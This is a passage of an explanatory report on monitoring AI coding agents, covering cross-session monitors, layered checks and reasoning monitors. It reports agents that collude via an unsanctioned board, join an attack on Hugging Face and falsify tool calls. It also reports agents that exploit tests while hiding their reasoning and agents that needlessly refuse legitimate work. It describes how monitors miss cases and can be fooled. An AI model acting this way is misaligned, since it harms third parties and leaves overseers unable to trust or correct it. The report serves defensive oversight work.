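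The study is small, with one family of models and unrefined prompts, and Azarafrooz works for a vendor, Intrinsec AI. The test used messages to agents in several lines of work, not full records of coding sessions. The exact ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. Still, an organisation that collects all its transcripts in one place and asks a model to look for trouble should not assume that the model will find it.

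### From many sessions to one alert

A more workable approach first reduces each session to a short summary of the user, the resources the agent touched, the amount of data it moved and how suspicious it looked. The system then links sessions that share an identity, a resource or a pattern of behaviour. If the count within a linked group passes a threshold, a model or a person reads the group's sessions together.

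In the failed deployment, the colleague's token links the two sessions. The summaries could include a keyed fingerprint instead of the token itself. This is a code computed from the token with a secret key, and it would match in both sessions without giving anyone a usable credential.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link sessions by pattern. Their system is meant for a provider whose customers might divide a cyberattack among many accounts. It handles each request in four steps:

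1. A model scores the request for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, then adds the request to the nearest one or starts a new cluster.
4. A second model reads related requests from other accounts if the new one is suspicious enough, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold.

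In this way, several mild suspicions can start a review that none of them would have started alone.

Clusters also reduce the computation the method needs. Regrouping all *N* earlier transcripts whenever a request arrives takes on the order of *N*² comparisons. Comparing the request with each transcript takes *N*, and comparing it with *M* cluster centres takes *M*. With a million transcripts in 1,000 clusters, the last approach needs 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. Few requests reached the second model, so about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

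Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75% with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

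The improvement is useful, but Brown and colleagues report that it narrows as harmless traffic grows, and most organisations would have far more than 100 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would wrongly interrupt about 150 of them. The monitoring model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and old by 2026 standards, so a newer one might do better. When attackers divide one job among accounts, the system can match the related pieces, but overeager agents working on separate tasks may not resemble one another.

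A monitor that reads many sessions also takes in text from many people, some of it hostile. Azarafrooz warns that fragments that are harmless in their own sessions can combine into a prompt injection against the monitor. When testers tried to mislead the second model with fake approvals and similar tricks, Brown and colleagues' system caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%).

### Apollo Research's Watcher

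Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* describes three parts of Watcher:

- Blocking monitors judge each tool call before it runs. Fixed rules settle the easy cases, a fast model handles most of the rest, and a stronger model with more of the transcript decides the unclear ones.
- Trailing monitors periodically read a window of the session. The default security monitor scores nine kinds of harm from 1 to 10, including exposed credentials and corrupted memory. If a score is high enough, Watcher can add a suggestion to the agent's context.
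- Analyzer collects graded sessions from the whole organisation. Security staff can sort and filter them, follow trends and receive alerts about flagged sessions.

A trailing monitor does not delay the agent, so Watcher can run it on a slower, more capable model. This suits problems that develop over many steps, such as an agent drifting from its task.

Analyzer covers the whole organisation, but its analysis seems limited to counting and sorting sessions that monitors have already graded one at a time. Apollo Research describes no step in which a model judges several sessions together. A security team might notice that credential leaks had doubled in a month. But each of the five exports of 300 records would probably receive a low score, and none of the steps described would add them up.

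The performance figures come from Apollo Research, which sells Watcher, and cover only the blocking monitors. According to its *Announcing Watcher Live*, the default configuration caught 92.9% of high-severity tool calls and blocked none of the benign ones. It added 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agent and 6% to 8% to the time. Apollo measured accuracy on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, into which it had inserted failures, and adjusted Watcher to do well on its own evaluations. Both accuracy figures exclude calls of medium severity (4 to 7 on Apollo's scale), which are probably the hardest to judge. Apollo gives no comparable figures for the trailing monitors or Analyzer, so Watcher's ability to find problems spread across sessions remains unmeasured.

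### What one agent's record could not show

The Hugging Face incident involved far more agents than any of these tests. Each agent in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation was supposed to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

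Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent run.

One transcript could show an agent reading a request on the board, deciding to help and acting on it, but not how many other agents had read the request or where the work had originated. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that led back to that coordinator. METR could establish this only by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

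Individual transcripts still contained many warning signs. Agents wrote in their reasoning about finding the board and recognised that the attack was outside their task. A session monitor with access to that reasoning could have flagged many of them. The incident is therefore weak evidence that detecting such behaviour requires cross-session analysis. It is better evidence that responders need this analysis to tell whether hundreds of alerts are separate problems or one operation, and which agents are directing it.

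Simply counting the agents that joined the board might also have raised the alarm earlier. More than 50 joined within a few hours of its first message on July 8, over two days before the attack began. METR did not test such an alarm. It would not have had to analyze the messages' content, but it would have had to distinguish the board from ordinary use of the service that hosted it.

The investigation also depended on what OpenAI searched for. It first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for the board's location and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR says its return visits, with this broader data and more time, substantially deepened its understanding of the incident.

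Even the larger set of transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of their own tool calls, although every case METR found was a small test.

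Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents for most of the analysis. This cost about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The reviewing agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents under review, which could make those agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was.

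### Privacy, retention and false links

Linking a developer's sessions over several months shows what they worked on, when, and how often they needed help. A manager could use that information to judge performance, even if the company told developers that the system was for security. An organisation can reduce this risk by linking sessions by resource first and revealing names only when a case needs investigation.

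The version of Watcher that Apollo Research hosts stores session records in Apollo's cloud. Customers can run the storage themselves, and Apollo says that sensitive logs then never leave the customer's control. That claim seems too strong for the default set-up because, according to Watcher's technical description, the default grading models require accounts with Anthropic and Google even in a self-hosted deployment. Those companies would presumably receive the session text that their models grade. Business customers can avoid this by using models they host themselves.

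Organisations also have to keep records for longer than the gap between related events. A day is enough for the five exports, and two days for the token. But an organisation that deletes everything after 30 days cannot connect a token that an agent found in January with its use in March. Keeping full transcripts for longer gives an intruder more to steal. A reasonable compromise is to delete transcripts early and keep the short summaries, though this leaves less detail when something goes wrong. With only summaries, METR might have been able to count the agents on the message board, but not find out why they joined the attack.

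Doubling the number of sessions roughly quadruples the number of false links, because *n* sessions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. At 10,000 sessions a day, there are about 50 million pairs. If a system wrongly links one pair in a million, it produces about 50 false links a day. With one real case a week, staff would have to work through about 350 false links to find it.

Comparing fewer pairs reduces the number of false links. If the organisation divides the 10,000 sessions into 100 equal groups by the main system each agent used, and compares sessions only within a group, the number of pairs falls to 495,000. At the same error rate, the system would produce one false link every two days. But it would miss connections between groups, such as a token that one agent finds in a code repository and another uses the next day on a production server.

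## Whether combined layers catch more

Every layer misses some dangerous actions, so most guidance recommends using several. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Each layer misses some cases.
2. Different layers miss different cases.
3. Therefore, fewer cases get past all the layers than past any one of them.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, presents layers as covering one another's gaps. The weak point in this argument is that people rarely measure whether one layer catches what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

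### When miss rates multiply

The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second check does as well on the dangerous actions the first one missed as on those it caught. In that case, if each check misses 10% of dangerous actions, 1% get past both.

How much more combined layers catch depends on whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the other nine add nothing to the first.

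Different checks on a coding agent can miss the same problem. If two checks read only the tool call, both can miss an upload that the agent has put inside a script. Checks may also depend on the same source of context. If compaction removes the user's "don't push" from the conversation, and a classifier and a model gateway read only the current conversation, neither receives that instruction.

The layers may also use the same or similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models write, defend and test the same software, some defects will escape all three. This may be why OpenAI's code reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code.

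Multiplying the layers' miss rates can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent takes 100 dangerous actions, of which 50 are shell commands and 50 are edits to project files. An action check covers only the commands and catches 40 of them, while code review covers only the edits and catches 40 of those. Each layer misses 60% of the total, so multiplication predicts that 36 actions get past both. Only 20 do, because each layer checks the actions that the other doesn't.

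### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session showed a dangerous command, can be used to count the dangerous commands that both the testers and the classifier missed. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures are calculated by subtraction.

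| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could block a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

Of the 1,053 commands, the testers missed 86.4% and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both (1,053 × 0.864 × 0.110). The actual number was 110, because the testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

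Still, shared errors explain only a small part of the result. The main problem was that the testers approved almost everything. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, raising the combined catch rate to only 90.5%.

The size of the overlap is also uncertain. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one command that both the testers and the classifier tended to miss could account for much of the overlap. The calculation assumes that a tester cannot overrule the classifier. If testers could overrule it and made the same choices, only the 137 commands that both refused would certainly have stayed blocked.

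The result applies to people answering a long series of permission prompts alongside this classifier. It does not carry over to code review or session review, where people have different information and a different task. Code reviewers read a finished change, and most of its edits never went to the classifier. Session reviewers can read the tool results that the classifier does not receive, and might discover that a token belongs to a colleague. Both kinds of reviewer may still miss a great deal.

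An organisation could measure what combining layers adds by planting known dangerous actions in test sessions, running every layer on all of them, and recording which layers caught each one.

### Two judges or a judge and a rule

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made this kind of comparison for checks on proposed actions. Yang ran both AgentTrust's fixed rules, which match patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges on the same 560 actions labelled for blocking.

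| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two pairs contain checks of similar accuracy, but four times as many dangerous actions got past the two judges. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

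Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, the ratio is about 2.1.

Using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge shared errors with the Claude and GPT judges about as much as the Claude judges did with one another. Apollo Research's results on session scores favoured combining judges from different companies, but for single actions, combining different kinds of check seems more useful.

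Similar overlap appears when models judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for a panel of ten at about 3.5 independent judges. An organisation that treats several models' agreement about an action as near-proof would therefore be overconfident.

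Yang also found that a check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing new when the rule layer was combined with three judges, because the judges had already caught those cases.

Judges may miss the same actions partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge. Difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, so Yang does not claim to know the cause.

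There are good reasons not to apply the 1.3% elsewhere. All 560 actions came from the AgentTrust project, whose developers had used many of them to tune or patch the rules. On the 87 actions from areas the rules did not target, such as cloud identity, the rules missed 53%. Even a fully independent check with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other check missed. On a dataset from another team, every check missed most of the dangerous code, and the rules' and judges' errors overlapped more. Yang also did not test attackers who adapt. An attacker who knows the rules' patterns can avoid them, leaving only the judge to catch the action.

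The miss rate also depends on how to count actions that a check refers to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. If the person behaved like Anthropic's testers, they would stop only about six of the 47. People might pay more attention to rare referrals than to frequent routine prompts, but an organisation should check this before counting referrals as catches.

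### Watching actions and watching reasoning

Anthropic argues that action checks and reasoning monitors complement each other, because an action check can catch a rule-breaking action even when the model conceals its harmful reasoning, and a reasoning monitor can catch a bad intention that shows in the reasoning when the actions look harmless. Anthropic also says that auto mode's two defences against planted instructions "compound" because the classifier never reads the text that misled the agent.

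Both arguments are plausible because the checks use different information, but both checks could still miss the same action. A model that expects monitoring might choose an action that looks innocent and also keep anything suspicious out of its reasoning, in which case both would fail.

The evidence so far mostly measures which kind of monitor is better. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything, across 24 test environments. Reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting. The published summary does not show which cases only one monitor caught, which is needed to tell whether combining monitors would catch more.

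Suppose a reasoning monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful sessions and an action monitor catches 60. Together they would catch only 90 if the reasoning monitor already catches every session the action monitor does, 96 if their errors are independent, and all 100 if the action monitor catches the 10 sessions the reasoning monitor misses. The combined total can't be worked out from the two scores alone.

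A proper test would run both monitors on the same harmful and harmless sessions and count what each caught alone, as the testers' table does. It should also compare the pair with a single monitor at the same overall false-alarm rate, because a single monitor can catch more just by raising more alarms. Some sessions should come from agents trying to evade both monitors. Outsiders could build part of this test from the material released with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes most of OpenAI's datasets for measuring monitorability.

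Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that AI developers report "uplift", which is how much a monitor improves when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. To show whether combining the two catches more than either alone, developers would also need to report how much a reasoning monitor improves when it can read the actions. This second measure becomes more important as reasoning becomes less informative, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

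An action check could be worth having even if a reasoning monitor would catch everything the check does, provided the monitor reads the session only afterwards.

### Turning past failures into rules

Review after the fact can also improve the checks that run earlier. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested a systematic way to do this.

They began with 461 records of coding agents going wrong, in each of which reviewers had identified the bad action. From each record, their method extracts what the agent did, in what situation and with what result, then writes a rule with five parts. In one example, an agent has to fix a bug and changes the failing test instead:

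- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the test so that it passes.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** the stage where the agent edits the project and checks its work.

After merging duplicates and overlapping rules, Dai and Wang had 15 sets of instructions, which they call guardrails. The agent loads only those relevant to its current work. One prohibits the agent from weakening a failing check unless changing it is part of the task. Breaking that rule is close to what went wrong in step 4 of the failed deployment.

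Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 other tasks three times with the instructions and three times without them. Each task included one step designed to provoke a mistake.

| | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Runs that completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
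| Runs that refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Runs that succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The instructions added 2.5% to the average cost of a run and 3.9% to its time. Chance could explain the fall in completed legitimate work, but not the rise in unnecessary refusals. Agents often responded to a planted problem by giving up on parts of the task they could still have done.

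The improvement is large, but the test favoured the method. The new tasks came from the same collection as the old ones, and all the test runs used one software project. Every task contained a planted problem, so the results do not show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work. The reviewers could tell which runs had the instructions. The test also did not compare the method with a short general warning, which might have had some of the same effect.

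More importantly, AgentGuard gives the agent advice that it can ignore, and doesn't block any actions. A third of the tasks produced abnormal behaviour both with and without the instructions. An organisation can turn some lessons into firmer controls. After the failed deployment, for example, it could write a hook that rejects any direct request to a public paste site. A rule about weakening tests is harder to enforce with a hook because it depends on what the user asked for.

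Yang's result with the cloud rules suggests that the most valuable records to learn from are those of harmful actions that got past every check. A new rule adds little if another layer already catches the same cases.

### What another layer costs

A slow action check delays the agent, while a session monitor with too many false alarms takes up investigators' time.

| Layer | Delay to the agent | Model calls | People's time | Cost of a false alarm |
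|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in the harness | Almost none | None | Writing and updating rules | A retry or an exception |
| Model check before actions | Up to several seconds per checked action | One or two per checked action | Handling referrals | A retry, or an abandoned task |
| Gateway that scans replies | The developer waits for the whole reply | None if it matches patterns | Running and securing the gateway | A failed request |
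| Code review | None until the merge | One or more per change | Reading changes | A delayed merge |
| Session review | None | One or more per session | Investigating alerts | An unnecessary investigation |

An extra layer reduces misses only if it catches cases the other layers miss, but any layer can add false alarms. If three checks each wrongly stop 0.4% of harmless calls, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 1.2%. In a session of 500 harmless calls, that means about six interruptions, compared with two from a single check.

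Too many interruptions can lead people to remove a layer. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

People seem more willing to object when they review something less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so this does not prove that plan review catches more harm, but it does suggest that a person's attention is better used on reviewing one plan than many individual commands.

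Making one layer cheaper can also increase the load on another. Anthropic no longer charges Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier, and reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Those users may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode caused even part of the increase, there is more code to review.

### Choosing layers for three settings

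A team of five developers probably has nobody to run a gateway or investigate alerts every day. Its best choice is a small number of checks that work differently and need little attention. A sandbox can limit what commands reach, fixed rules can forbid the few actions that must never happen, and the harness's own classifier can screen the rest. The team can require pull requests for the main branch and have a person read any change to deployment scripts or access rules. It can keep session records for investigating incidents without reviewing them all. A second model to check every action would probably be a poor use of its money.

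A company with hundreds of developers may not know which coding tools people use, whose credentials they hold, or whether two sessions belong to the same job. A small team can mostly solve these problems by talking. A gateway is easier to justify at the larger company because it can issue separate keys, keep real credentials off laptops and count exports across sessions. Managed settings can apply the same rules to everyone. Garner Health, for example, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

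A company of this size can also afford automated session review, although staff time costs more than the models. Checking 20,000 sessions a month for one type of failure costs $880 with Apollo Research's cheapest recommended pair of models. If the monitor flags 1% of sessions and each flagged session takes 15 minutes to investigate, the company also needs 50 hours of staff time a month. It should decide who will do that work before turning the monitor on.

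An AI laboratory has the strongest reason to use every layer, because its agents may be more capable than any released model and their behaviour is less well known. It can also read its agents' private reasoning. The Hugging Face incident showed that a laboratory's monitoring has to cover training and evaluation as well as ordinary coding.

But a laboratory, unlike other organisations, can damage its own reasoning monitor through training. If it trains a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flags, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents under heavy training pressure of this kind kept exploiting their tests while their reasoning looked harmless. Using past failures to write rules, as AgentGuard does, avoids this risk because it does not retrain the model.

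A laboratory also needs outsiders to check its monitoring, since it builds both the agents and the monitors. Davies and Bearman recommend publishing five indicators, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of them. They want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent body, to repeat their audit with access to the models' raw reasoning. With that access, evaluators could also measure how often a laboratory's action checks and reasoning monitors miss the same cases.
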